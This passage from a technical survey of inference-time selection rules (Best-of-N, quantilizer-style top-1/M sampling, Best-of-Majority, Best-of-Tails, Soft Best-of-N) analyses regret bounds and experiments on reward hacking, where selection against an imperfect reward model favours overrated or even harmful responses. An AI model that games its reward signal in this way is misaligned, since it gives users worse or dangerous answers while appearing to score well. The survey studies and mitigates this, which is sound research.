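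Sriraman and Block argue that these measures fit practice better. Developers train reward models on comparisons and usually evaluate language models on open-ended tasks by counting wins. Rescaling the scores changes $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ but not $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ or Best-of-N's choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the number of comparisons needed to learn accurate numerical rewards can grow exponentially with the reward range. Sriraman and Block therefore expect $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ to be much smaller than $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$ in practice, though they do not prove this.

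Reward hacking still occurs. In the boiling-point example, Best-of-N's win rate peaks at 0.79 when $N = 10$ and is below one half for all $N \geq 65$.

### Neither kind of error bounds the other

Sriraman and Block also use rescaling to show that squared error can be large even when no pairs are misordered. If half of the responses have a true reward of 1 and the other half 0, and the reward model multiplies every reward by 0.01, then $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} = 0$ but $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.70$.

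Their example in the other direction has many responses of nearly equal quality. In it, 10% of responses have reward 1 and the rest have rewards spread evenly between 0 and $\varepsilon/2$, for some tiny $\varepsilon$. The reward model adds or subtracts $\varepsilon$ at random each time it scores a response, so $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = \varepsilon$. When it compares two of the nearly equal responses, the errors have opposite signs half the time. In those cases the errors determine the order, and half of the resulting orders are wrong. The pairwise error is therefore at least $0.9^2/4 \approx 0.20$, however small $\varepsilon$ is. These mistakes can lose many comparisons while barely lowering the reward.

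Misordering few pairs does not guarantee a high expected reward. Sriraman and Block prove this by letting true rewards grow without limit (Proposition 3), but it can also happen when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that 98% of responses have a true reward of 0, 1% have a reward of 0.01, and 1% have a reward of 1. If the reward model's only mistake is to rank the 0.01 group above the group with reward 1, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is only 0.0002. With a large $N$, Best-of-N almost always returns a response with reward 0.01. Its win rate is 0.985, compared with 0.995 for a comparator that always returns a response with reward 1, but its expected reward is 0.01 instead of 1.

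### The guarantee for Best-of-N

Theorem 3 of Sriraman and Block bounds the win-rate regret of Best-of-N against any comparator. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$N \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + E_N.$$

The $N \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ term is the cost of trusting the reward model, and the excess-mass divergence $E_N$ is the cost of not finding responses as good as the comparator's. The proof picks a cap $M$ and replaces the comparator with the closest distribution whose density ratios never exceed $M$. It then has three parts:

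1. Capping the comparator changes its win rate by at most $E_M$. The capped comparator gives no response more than $M$ times as often as the base model does, so switching from $r^*$ to $\hat r$ changes its win rate by at most $M \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$.
2. Judged by $\hat r$, Best-of-N does at least as well as a rejection sampler that imitates the capped comparator using the same batch. The sampler accepts nothing with probability at most $e^{-N/M}$.
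3. Best-of-N returns no response more than $N$ times as often as the base model does, so $\hat r$ overstates its win rate by at most $N \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$.

The regret is therefore at most

$$E_M + (M + N)\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + e^{-N/M}.$$

Setting $M = N/\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})$ reduces the last term to $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$.

If we know only the coverage coefficient $C$, we can use $E_M \le C/M$. Ignoring logarithms, the best $N$ is $\sqrt{C/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}$ and the regret is of order $\sqrt{C \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}$. For $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} = 0.001$, this gives 100 samples and a regret bound of about 0.2.

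The reward model must be very accurate for this bound to be useful at large $N$. If it misorders one pair in ten, $N \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ reaches 1 at $N = 10$, and the theorem guarantees nothing for $N \ge 10$. Best-of-N may still do well, because the theorem allows for the worst case, in which the errors all fall on the responses Best-of-N is most likely to return.

### The floor for every selection rule

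Theorem 4 shows that no selection rule can do much better in the worst case. For any rule and any $\varepsilon < 1/2$, there are a true reward, a reward model with $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} \le \varepsilon$, and a comparator for which the regret is at least a constant times

$$\inf_{M \ge 1}\,\{M \cdot \varepsilon + E_M\}.$$

The theorem assumes that the base model spreads its probability finely enough for some set of responses to have any probability the proof requires. As in the floor for expected reward, every response gets the same score, and the adversary chooses the rest of the task after seeing the rule's output distribution:

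1. Responses that the rule returns at most twice as often as the base model does make up at least half of the base model's probability. Choose a set $A$ of such responses with base-model probability $\varepsilon$. The rule returns a response from $A$ with probability at most $2\varepsilon$.
2. Let the true reward be 1 on $A$ and 0 elsewhere. The pairwise error is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$.
3. Let the comparator answer from $A$ with probability $K\varepsilon$, where $4 \le K \le 1/\varepsilon$. Its win rate exceeds the rule's by at least $\tfrac12(K\varepsilon - 2\varepsilon) \ge \tfrac14 K\varepsilon$, while the infimum above equals $K\varepsilon$.

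Choosing $K = \sqrt{(C-1)/\varepsilon}$ gives a comparator with coverage coefficient at most $C$. For $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that comparator answers from $A$ about 9.5% of the time, and every rule has regret of at least 0.046. With this choice of $K$, the lower bound on regret grows like $\sqrt{C \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}$, as does the upper bound for Best-of-N.

### What happens to the earlier hard task

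Huang and colleagues used a three-response task to argue against Best-of-N. With $C = 10$, $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.01$ and $N = 2{,}500$, the base model gives an ordinary response (worth 0) about 90% of the time, a good one (worth 1) 10% of the time, and an overrated one (worth 0.5) once in 5,000 draws. Best-of-2,500 returns the overrated response 39% of the time and loses 0.5 each time, so its expected-reward regret is 0.20.

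In a comparison, however, the overrated response still beats the ordinary one. Its win rate is 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the good response, so the win-rate regret is only 0.02. More generally, a rare response with an extreme reward can change an average a lot but hardly changes the other responses' percentiles.

Some such errors do lower the win rate. If the overrated response were worth 0, it would tie with the ordinary one and have a win rate of about 0.45. Returning it 39% of the time would then lower the overall win rate by 0.20 too.

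### Choosing at random from the top

To stop reward hacking at large $N$, Sriraman and Block propose a rule that draws $N$ responses, keeps the top $\lceil N/M \rceil$ by score, and returns one of them at random. The rule is the same as Best-of-N when $N \le M$. For larger $N$, it never returns a response more than $M$ times as often as the base model does.

The rule comes from maximizing

$$\hat J(\pi) - R_{\max} \cdot E_M(\pi),$$

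where $\hat J$ is the expected reward-model score and $E_M(\pi)$ is the excess-mass divergence of $\pi$ itself. Raising a density ratio above $M$ costs $R_{\max}$ per unit of probability, and moving that probability to a better response can never gain more than $R_{\max}$ in score. The solution can therefore keep every ratio at or below $M$. Under that cap, the highest expected score comes from giving the top-scoring responses a ratio of exactly $M$ until the probability runs out. This happens when they make up $1/M$ of the base model's probability, so the solution is the base model restricted to its top $1/M$ by score.

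Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had proposed such a rule for software agents in general, calling it a "quantilizer". MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates the rule with the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, which may cause a crash because its objective does not include avoiding one. The cap makes any harm at most $M$ times as likely as under the base distribution, even if the score does not account for that harm.

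Theorem 5 bounds the rule's win-rate regret, up to a constant, by

$$E_M + M \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \frac1N.$$

The proof follows the one for Best-of-N, with the cap $M$ in place of $N$ in its last part. The new term $1/N$ accounts for estimating the cutoff from a finite batch. For a fixed $M$, the bound only improves as $N$ grows.

The three responses from the previous section have base-model probabilities 0.90 (common), 0.09 (better) and 0.01 (overrated). With $M = 10$, the top tenth is exactly the better and overrated responses.

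| $N$ | Win rate of Best-of-N | Win rate of the top-tenth rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Limit | 0.005 | 0.86 |

In the limit, the rule returns the better response 90% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.54, while InferenceTimePessimism, the chi-squared rule, gets 0.49 at its best $\beta$.

A developer still has to choose $M$. With $M = 1{,}000$ in this example, the rule does no better than Best-of-N up to $N = 1{,}000$ and ends up always returning the overrated response. Sriraman and Block expect Best-of-N to remain the dominant method where no monotone guarantee is required. The top-$1/M$ rule also has the same worst-case weakness in expected reward as a tuned Best-of-N, because one cap again determines both how often it can return rare good responses and how much it relies on the reward model.

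### Where the chi-squared rule does worse

Proposition 2 of Sriraman and Block states that the best win-rate regret of the chi-squared rule, over all $\beta$, can be any number of times larger than that of the top-$1/M$ rule at its best $M$. The following task has the form used in their proof:

| Response | Base-model probability | Reward-model score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0 | 0.5 |
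| Good | 0.099 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Overrated | 0.001 | 1 | 0 |

With $M = 10$, the top-$1/M$ rule returns the overrated response 1% of the time and has a regret of 0.0095 against a comparator that always returns the good response. The chi-squared rule weights responses in proportion to their score above a cutoff, so the overrated response gets at least ten times the weight of the good one whenever the rule excludes the ordinary one. At the best $\beta$, the chi-squared rule returns the overrated response 9% of the time and has a regret of 0.087.

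The chi-squared rule's guarantee does not cover this task. The reward model misorders only 0.2% of pairs, but its $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is 0.55 because it scores the ordinary and good responses far too low.

The failure also depends on the scale of the scores. If a developer replaces each score with its percentile under the base model, the good responses score 0.95 and the overrated ones 1.00, and the chi-squared rule's regret falls to 0.0104. In general, the chi-squared penalty applied to percentiles can match the ideal top-$1/M$ rule's win rate under $\hat r$ while keeping every density ratio at or below $\tfrac43 M$, so its guarantee is nearly the same. Proposition 2 is therefore a good reason not to use raw scores when only their order is reliable, but a weaker reason to avoid the chi-squared penalty.

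### Winning against another model

Evaluators often compare responses with those of a strong outside model instead of the base model. Sriraman and Block extend their bounds to any baseline distribution whose density ratio against the base model never exceeds some number $L$. For Best-of-N, Theorem 6 multiplies the error term by $L$, giving roughly $L \cdot N \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + E_N$. For the top-$1/M$ rule, Theorem 7 gives

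$$L \cdot E_M + L \cdot M \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \sqrt{M/N}.$$

The last term shrinks more slowly than $1/N$ because many of the baseline's responses may score close to the cutoff, and then a small error in estimating the cutoff changes many outcomes.

The factor $L$ severely limits these theorems because, like $C_\infty$, it is a maximum density ratio that can be enormous for long responses. Sriraman and Block leave open whether the factor is necessary. Measuring the pairwise error on the comparisons that matter, each between one base-model response and one baseline response, removes $L$ from the error term, because the change of measure then involves only the selection rule's density ratios.

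### How far the two results disagree

Sriraman and Block acknowledge that their theorems do not formally contradict the earlier ones, since the settings differ. But they also describe the suboptimality of Best-of-N as an artifact of the earlier assumptions, which is a stronger claim than their theorems support. The earlier result still holds for expected reward and squared error.

The new conclusion depends partly on how we measure the reward model's error, not only on the switch to win rate. Suppose success is still expected reward on a scale from 0 to 1, but we measure the reward model by its mean absolute error. The proofs of Theorems 3 and 4 then work almost unchanged. Best-of-N still multiplies the error by at most $N$, and the reward model in the lower-bound task has a mean absolute error of exactly $\varepsilon$. Best-of-N is therefore near-optimal for expected reward as well. Squared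 error changes this because an error of 0.5 counts only a quarter as much as an error of 1. An adversary can use such moderate errors to make more responses misleading, which gives a rule that penalizes rare responses an advantage over Best-of-N.

| Measure of success | Measure of reward-model error | Worst-case result for tuned Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | Mean squared error | Suboptimal |
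| Expected reward | Mean absolute error | Optimal up to logarithms |
| Expected reward | Pairwise error | No useful guarantee for any rule |
| Win rate | Pairwise error | Optimal up to logarithms |
| Win rate | Mean squared error | No useful guarantee for any rule |

Later papers have used one framework or the other without settling the choice. *Privacy Without Regret* keeps expected reward and squared error. Hosseini and colleagues still describe Best-of-N as suboptimal, citing the 2025 result, although their own objective counts wins against the strongest possible opponent. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, object that both frameworks start from a reward model whose error is already known to be small. They ask when a system can learn to pick a right response from labeled examples, and their method learns to compare pairs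 and then runs a tournament among the candidates. Their rewards are right-or-wrong, so win-rate regret is exactly half of expected-reward regret and the two objectives agree.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust any average measure of error. At $N = 64$, about half of the responses Best-of-N chooses come from the top 1% by score, but errors confined to that 1% barely affect $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$.

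They also study scores that equal a bounded true reward plus independent noise. As $N$ grows, the expected true reward approaches its maximum under Gaussian noise and levels off under Laplace noise. Under heavier-tailed noise, such as Student-t, it eventually returns to the base model's average. In one simulation where the noise was larger for worse responses, true reward fell at large $N$ even though the reward model's rank accuracy was 0.83.

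### When each objective fits

Win rate suits tasks such as casual conversation or creative writing, where people can say which response they prefer but not by how much. It is also the natural choice when the developer's goal is to win such comparisons. But it barely reflects differences among the best responses. Beirami and colleagues proved that Best-of-N wins against the base model at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time. Going from 19 samples to 99 therefore raises that limit only from 0.95 to 0.99, even if the additional samples include a far better answer.

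Expected reward is a better measure when the size of a success or failure matters, as with money or physical harm. Suppose a user asks about a medicine, and the base model gives a safe answer worth 0.90 in 99% of cases. It gives a slightly clearer safe answer worth 0.91 in 0.98% of cases, and a confident answer with a fatal dose, worth 0, in 0.02%. The reward model ranks the fatal answer first and the clearer one second.

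The top-$1/M$ rule with $M = 100$ then returns the clearer answer 98% of the time and the fatal one 2% of the time, up from 0.02% under the base model. Its win rate is 0.975 and $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is only 0.0004, but its expected reward is 0.892, lower than the base model's 0.900.

Expected reward reflects this failure only if someone has assigned the fatal answer a low enough value. Comparisons alone can't determine that value, because a fatal answer and a slightly unclear one each count as one loss.

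## What do other selection rules achieve against these limits?

InferenceTimePessimism and the top-$1/M$ rule prevent reward hacking by limiting how much more often they return any given response than the base model does. Both choose among the samples using only the samples' scores. Some newer rules use more information, such as how often each answer repeats.

### Best-of-Majority

Math and programming benchmarks often allow several attempts at a problem and count it as solved if any attempt is right. Di, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Majority*, study rules that draw $N$ responses and submit up to $k$ of them. Only the best submission counts, so the regret is

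$$J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \le k} r^*(y_i)\Big].$$

They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that a single best answer $y^*$ has a true reward of 1. The comparator always gives $y^*$, so the coverage coefficient is simply $C = C_\infty = 1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*)$. Best-of-Majority works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ responses and compute each distinct answer's share of the draws.
2. Discard every answer whose share is below a threshold $\tau$.
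3. Submit the $k$ remaining answers with the highest reward-model scores, or all of them if fewer than $k$ remain.

In the boiling-point example, the best answer has base-model probability 0.09 and the overrated one 0.01. With $k = 1$, $\tau = 0.0675$ and 100 draws, the expected true reward is 0.92 for Best-of-Majority and 0.37 for Best-of-N. With 1,000 draws, it is more than 0.99 for Best-of-Majority and almost zero for Best-of-N. Plain majority voting, which returns the most common answer, would choose "100 °C." and get a true reward of 0.4.

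#### The guarantee and its proof

The bound needs one more quantity, the reward model's error on the best answer, $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} = |\hat r(y^*) - r^*(y^*)|$. This can never exceed $\sqrt{C}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. With $\tau = 3/(4C)$, Di and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + 2\sqrt{\frac{C}{k}}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} + 5C\,e^{-N/(32C)}.$$

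The last term becomes negligible once $N$ is of order $C$, up to a logarithm. For $C = 10$, $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.01$ and $k = 1$, it falls below the middle term after about 2,100 draws. The proof has three steps:

1. With high probability, the best answer passes the filter, and every answer that passes has a base-model probability of at least $1/(4C)$.
2. If the rule does not submit the best answer, it must have submitted $k$ others that score at least as high. Their scores are all at least $1 - \varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$.
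3. An error of $\Delta_i$ on submission $i$ adds at least $\Delta_i^2/(4C)$ to the mean squared error. The sum of the $\Delta_i^2$ is therefore at most $4C\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$, and at least one submission has an error of at most $2\sqrt{C/k}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$.

The filter is a form of pessimism because it discards rare responses, the only ones on which the reward model can be badly wrong. An answer's share of the draws estimates its base-model probability, so the rule can identify rare answers without access to the probabilities. More submissions help because the reward model would have to overrate $k$ different answers for the rule to fail, and a fixed mean squared error limits how much it can overrate them all.

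No rule can do better by more than a constant factor when $C \ge 2k$. Suppose that $2k$ answers each have base-model probability $1/C$ and the same top score. One is worth 1, and the others are worth slightly less. A rule that submits $k$ of them cannot tell which is best, so for some choice of the best answer it misses at least half the time. Making the gap as large as the permitted error allows gives a regret of at least

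$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac{C}{2k-1}}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}.$$

For $k = 1$, this is the earlier floor of $\tfrac12\sqrt{C}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.05$, the floor falls from 0.25 for one submission to 0.083 for five. A similar construction forces a regret of $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}/2$ for any such $k$. Extra submissions therefore help little in the worst case if the reward model badly underrates the best answer.

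#### Comparison with earlier rules

Di and colleagues prove that Best-of-N with $k$ submissions has a worst-case regret of at least order $\sqrt{N/k}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ once $N \ge C$, until this bound reaches a constant. With one submission, a well-tuned Best-of-N is already near-optimal on tasks with a single right answer. Best-of-Majority's advantage there is that drawing too many samples does no harm. Di and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that Best-of-N cannot achieve the $1/\sqrt{k}$ improvement with several submissions.

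Best-of-Majority needs about $C$ samples, fewer than the $\sqrt{C}/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ that InferenceTimePessimism uses. This doesn't contradict the earlier lower bound on samples, because the two results use different comparators. The comparator in the lower bound sometimes gives very rare responses, while the one for Best-of-Majority always gives the same answer, which appears about once in $C$ samples.

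Di and colleagues call a rule scaling-monotonic if, for fixed $C$ and $k$, its regret falls below any target once $N$ is large enough and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ small enough. Performance under such a rule can still drop slightly as $N$ grows, although they say the property guarantees that it does not. In the boiling-point example, an answer needs only one appearance to pass the filter up to $N = 14$. At $N = 15$ it needs two, and the expected reward drops from 0.78 to 0.75.

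#### Choosing the threshold

Setting $\tau = 3/(4C)$ requires knowing how likely the base model is to give the best answer. If $\tau$ is four times too low, the error term doubles. If $\tau$ is higher than the best answer's probability, the filter eventually discards that answer, however high its score.

A shared threshold also fails on the earlier pair of prompts. The top-scoring answer has probability 1/1000 on both, but it is wrong on the easy prompt and right on the hard one. Any shared threshold is equally likely to keep that answer on both prompts, so average accuracy with one submission never exceeds 50%.

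The filter also works only when answers repeat. Two independently written essays almost never match word for word, so each makes up $1/N$ of the draws. A threshold above $1/N$ then discards every essay, while a lower one keeps them all, which makes the rule the same as Best-of-N.

#### Experiments

Di and colleagues tested the rule on math problems, using Qwen3-4B as the language model and AceMath-7B as the reward model. They drew 500 responses per problem (2,000 for GSM8K), grouped those with equivalent final answers, and scored each group by the average score of its responses. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

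| Rule | MATH-500, $k=1$ | MATH-500, $k=10$ | AIME24, $k=1$ | AIME24, $k=10$ | GSM8K, $k=1$ | GSM8K, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 83.6 | 90.0 | 53.3 | 73.3 | 83.6 | 93.3 |
| Best-of-Majority, $\tau = 0.005$ | 86.8 | 90.2 | 53.3 | 70.0 | 85.3 | 92.4 |
| Best-of-Majority, $\tau = 0.015$ | 87.4 | 89.8 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Majority voting | 86.4 | 90.0 | 36.7 | 60.0 | 82.7 | 93.0 |

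With one submission, the filter adds 3 to 4 points to Best-of-N on MATH-500, but majority voting does almost as well. On the 30 competition problems of AIME24, majority voting does much worse, and the filter at its best tested threshold (0.003) solves one more problem than Best-of-N.

With ten submissions, a high threshold can reduce the number of problems solved. At $\tau = 0.015$, the rule solves 18 of the AIME24 problems, while Best-of-N solves 22. The filter can remove a right answer but cannot lower its rank among the answers that remain, so on at least four problems the right answer must have made up less than 1.5% of the draws.

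In another test on AIME24, Di and colleagues varied $N$ from 100 to 2,000. Best-of-N's accuracy tended to fall as $N$ grew, while Best-of-Majority's stayed fairly steady and was higher from $N = 200$ onward. They found the same overall pattern with a weaker reward model.

This version of Best-of-N may be unusually weak, because ranking answers by average score favors rare ones. Suppose that a wrong answer appears once and scores 0.9, while the right answer appears 200 times with an average score of 0.8 and a top score of 0.99. Ordinary Best-of-N would return the right answer, but this version would return the wrong one.

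### Best-of-Tails

Hsu and colleagues argue that the right amount of caution varies between prompts and can be judged from the scores. Their rule, Best-of-Tails, moves between the exponential weights of a KL penalty and the linear weights of a chi-squared penalty.

They start from a bound for any rule that reweights the base model's responses by score. Let $p$ be the distribution the rule aims for, $C_p$ its coverage coefficient, and $\hat p$ the distribution it achieves with $N$ samples. Let $\|\hat r\|$ be the root mean square score under the base model. The regret is then at most

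$$2R_{\max}\,\text{TV}(\hat p, p) - \big[\hat J(p) - \hat J(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + \sqrt{C-1}\,\big(\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} + \|\hat r\|\big) + \sqrt{C_p}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}.$$

The total variation term is the loss from having finitely many samples, and the expression in brackets is the gain in score. The term with $\sqrt{C-1}$ depends only on the comparator, and the last term bounds how much the reward model overestimates the output's reward.

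The bound is too loose to guarantee much. In the boiling-point example with a perfect reward model and unlimited samples, a rule that always returns the best answer has zero regret, but the bound is 1.23. Measuring scores relative to their average would reduce the bound to about 0.10. Hsu and colleagues mainly use the bound to compare rules by the terms that depend on $p$.

#### Estimating the tail

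After scaling scores to lie between 0 and 1, they model the top of the distribution by

$$\mathbb{P}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[1 - \hat r(y) \le u\big] = u^{1/\kappa}.$$

If $\kappa = 10$, about 79% of responses score at least 0.9. If $\kappa = 1$, 10% do, and if $\kappa = 0.1$, only one in ten billion does. Hsu and colleagues call a large $\kappa$ a heavy tail, although the term usually describes distributions with rare, extreme values. The rule works as follows:

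1. Draw $N$ responses and sort their scores from highest to lowest, $r_{(1)} \ge r_{(2)} \ge \dots$
2. Estimate $\kappa$ from the top $K \approx \sqrt N$ scores with the Hill estimator,
$$\hat\kappa = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1 - r_{(K+1)}}{1 - r_{(i)}}.$$
3. Set $q = 1 + \hat\kappa/(\hat\kappa + \kappa_0)$, where $\kappa_0$ is the median estimate across prompts.
4. Return one of the $N$ responses at random, with probability proportional to
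$$\left(1 + \frac{(q-1)\,\hat r(y)}{\beta}\right)^{1/(q-1)}.$$

The weights come from a penalty based on the Tsallis divergence, $(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^q] - 1)/(q-1)$, where $w$ is the density ratio of the rule's output. This divergence approaches the KL divergence as $q$ approaches 1 and equals the chi-squared divergence at $q = 2$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the density ratio can reach 36 for $q = 1.5$, compared with 11 for the chi-squared penalty and about 22,000 for KL.

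A cautious selection rule that avoids the very highest scores can still return a response that scores well if many responses score near the top, but it may exclude the only good responses if high scores are rare.

#### Problems with the argument

Best-of-Tails uses only samples and scores, so the regret floor for all selection rules still applies to it.

The mathematical case for linear weights at large $\kappa$ is also weaker than the published formulas suggest. They use an approximation in which the loss from overrating under exponential weights grows like $1/\beta^2$. At $\beta = 0.1$ and with many samples, the formulas favor linear weights once $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ exceeds 0.018. Computing the exponential term exactly raises this threshold to 0.50, which is a very large error on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison is also unfair because it gives both kinds of weights the same $\beta$.

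Hsu and colleagues omit the cutoff here, as they do in their formula for InferenceTimePessimism. In the three-response example with $q = 1.5$, the published weights achieve at most 0.34. With the cutoff, they would achieve up to 0.42.

The Hill estimate also depends on the maximum possible score. If the maximum is 1 and the top four scores are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, then $K = 3$ gives $\hat\kappa = 1.46$. Subtracting 0.2 from every score while keeping the maximum at 1 lowers the estimate to 0.45, even though the differences between scores are the same. Reward models trained on comparisons have no natural maximum score, so a developer has to choose one. The estimate is noisy too, with a standard error of roughly 32% at $N = 100$. Hsu and colleagues warn that it can be unreliable below 50 samples.

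#### Experiments

Hsu and colleagues tested 36 combinations of three language models (2 to 7 billion parameters), four reward models, and three sets of math and science questions, using up to 1,024 samples per prompt. Best-of-N and its softmax version usually gained accuracy at first, then lost it as the reward-model score kept rising. InferenceTimePessimism leveled off early.

Best-of-Tails usually reached a high peak and then declined little or not at all as $N$ grew, but its advantage varied. It beat every alternative on MATH with Mistral-7B and the Gemma reward model. It only matched Best-of-N on MMLU with Llama-3-3B and the Llama reward model, and behaved like InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K with Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma reward model. On open-ended instructions, where a separate reward model stood in for human judges, it again kept its gains at large $N$.

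### Soft Best-of-N

A simpler way to soften Best-of-N is to choose among the $N$ samples at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(\hat r(y)/\beta)$. This rule, Soft Best-of-N, becomes Best-of-N as $\beta$ approaches zero and returns a plain sample from the base model when $\beta$ is very large. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, show that, for rewards between 0 and 1, its density ratio is at most

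$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,e^{-1/\beta}}.$$

This is at most the smaller of $N$ and $e^{1/\beta}$. A fixed $\beta$ therefore limits reward hacking at every $N$, but the limit is loose when $\beta$ is small.

#### The regret bound

Let $\hat C$ be one divided by the base-model probability of the top-scoring responses, and let $C$ be the same quantity for the truly best ones. Aminian and colleagues bound the regret by

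$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\beta}\,\big(\sqrt{\hat C} + \sqrt{C}\big) + \sqrt{2\log\left(1 + \frac{\hat C - 1}{N}\right)} + \beta\log C,$$

where

$$\varepsilon_\beta = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{(\hat r - r^*)^2/\beta}\big].$$

The quantity $\varepsilon_\beta$ lies between $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$ and the largest squared error on any response. It approaches the first as $\beta$ grows and the second as $\beta$ shrinks. The bound does not grow with $N$, but $\hat C$ can be enormous because the highest-scoring response may be extremely rare.

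Aminian and colleagues use the bound to argue for softening. As $\beta$ falls, $\beta\log C$ shrinks but $\varepsilon_\beta$ grows, so some intermediate $\beta$ may be best. In one of their numerical examples, the reward model misjudges 5% of responses on a right-or-wrong task, with $C = \hat C = 20$ and $N = 256$. The bound is 9.3 for Best-of-N and 5.2 for Soft Best-of-N at its best $\beta$, but the regret can't exceed 1.

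Even the comparison between these values is misleading. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, and then replaces it with the larger $\sqrt{\varepsilon_\beta}$. Without that replacement, the bound for Best-of-N is 2.4, and softening can only increase it. A better argument for softening would replace $\hat C$ with the smaller coverage coefficient of the softened distribution.

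They also assume that both rewards are percentiles, spread uniformly between 0 and 1 under the base model, so expected reward equals win rate. However, an exactly uniform reward would give the best response a probability of zero and make $C$ infinite. The upper bound still holds because its proof does not use uniformity.

#### Percentiles and experiments

Using percentiles instead of raw scores can improve the rule considerably. In the three-response example with many samples, percentiles raise its best expected reward from 0.28 to 0.49, the same as InferenceTimePessimism achieves with raw scores. The overrated response has a much higher raw score than the better one, but their percentiles are close together, so exponential weights favor the overrated response less strongly.

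Aminian and colleagues tested Soft Best-of-N on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They sampled up to 256 responses per prompt from OLMo 2, a language model with one billion parameters. They converted reward-model scores to percentiles and had GPT-4o judge harmlessness. With a weak reward model, Best-of-N got worse at large $N$, and Soft Best-of-N declined less. The effects were small, with average scores between roughly 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

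InferenceTimePessimism performed about as well as Soft Best-of-N in their tests. They prefer Soft Best-of-N because it is simpler and, by their count, has one fewer setting to tune. That count includes the rejection sampling cap as a setting, but InferenceTimePessimism can compute it from $\beta$ and the cutoff.

### Which rules need true rewards for tuning?

Each rule has at least one setting that the samples and scores alone cannot determine.

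| Rule | Main setting | Guarantee for large $N$ with that setting fixed | What a good choice requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-Majority | Threshold $\tau$ | Matches the floor up to a constant if $\tau = 3/(4C)$ | The probability of the best answer |
| Best-of-Tails | Strength $\beta$ | Limited overrating, but no match with the floor | Some true rewards |
| Soft Best-of-N | Strength $\beta$ | Limited overrating, but no match with the floor | Some true rewards |
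| Best-of-N | $N$ itself | None | Some true rewards |

Aminian and colleagues chose $\beta$ by trying a range of values. Khalaf and colleagues instead calculate where true reward stops rising as $N$ grows, using responses with known true rewards. For Soft Best-of-N with many samples, there is a similar condition for $\beta$. If $p$ is the rule's output distribution, then

$$\frac{dJ(p)}{d(1/\beta)} = \text{Cov}_{y \sim p}\big(r^*(y),\, \hat r(y)\big).$$

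Reducing $\beta$ helps as long as, among the responses the rule already returns, those with higher scores have higher true reward on average. In the three-response example with raw scores, the covariance between score and true reward reaches zero at $\beta \approx 0.25$, where the true reward peaks.

A developer needs labeled examples of the reward model's mistakes to estimate this covariance. The overrated response has probability 0.01, so a labeled set of 100 base-model responses has a 37% chance of omitting it. The covariance would then appear positive for every $\beta$, and the developer would keep reducing $\beta$ until the rule became Best-of-N.

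## Do experiments agree with the theory?

If the theory describes real models, Best-of-N with an imperfect reward model should eventually lose accuracy as $N$ grows, and InferenceTimePessimism should not. Huang and colleagues tested both predictions on math and science questions. Best-of-N's accuracy declined mainly when the reward model was weak. Their results do not show that InferenceTimePessimism beats a well-tuned Best-of-N.

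### The 2025 experiments

The questions were the roughly 1,000 grade-school problems in the GSM8K test set, 512 problems from the harder MATH set, and about 200 college math and chemistry questions from MMLU. A response got a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 otherwise. The base models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the four reward models had 1.4 to 8 billion.

Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses for each question and base model. They drew 50 random subsets of $N$ responses from this pool, with $N$ up to 8,192, and averaged each rule's accuracy over the subsets.

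Their tables compare Best-of-8,192 with InferenceTimePessimism at its best $\beta$ across 44 combinations of base model, benchmark and reward model. They report each result as a percentage lift over the base model's accuracy. For example, if the base model solves 20% of the problems, a lift of 10% means the method solves 22%.

Only six of the 44 differences exceed twice their standard error, if we treat the errors of the two rules as independent. Chance alone would produce about two. The six are:

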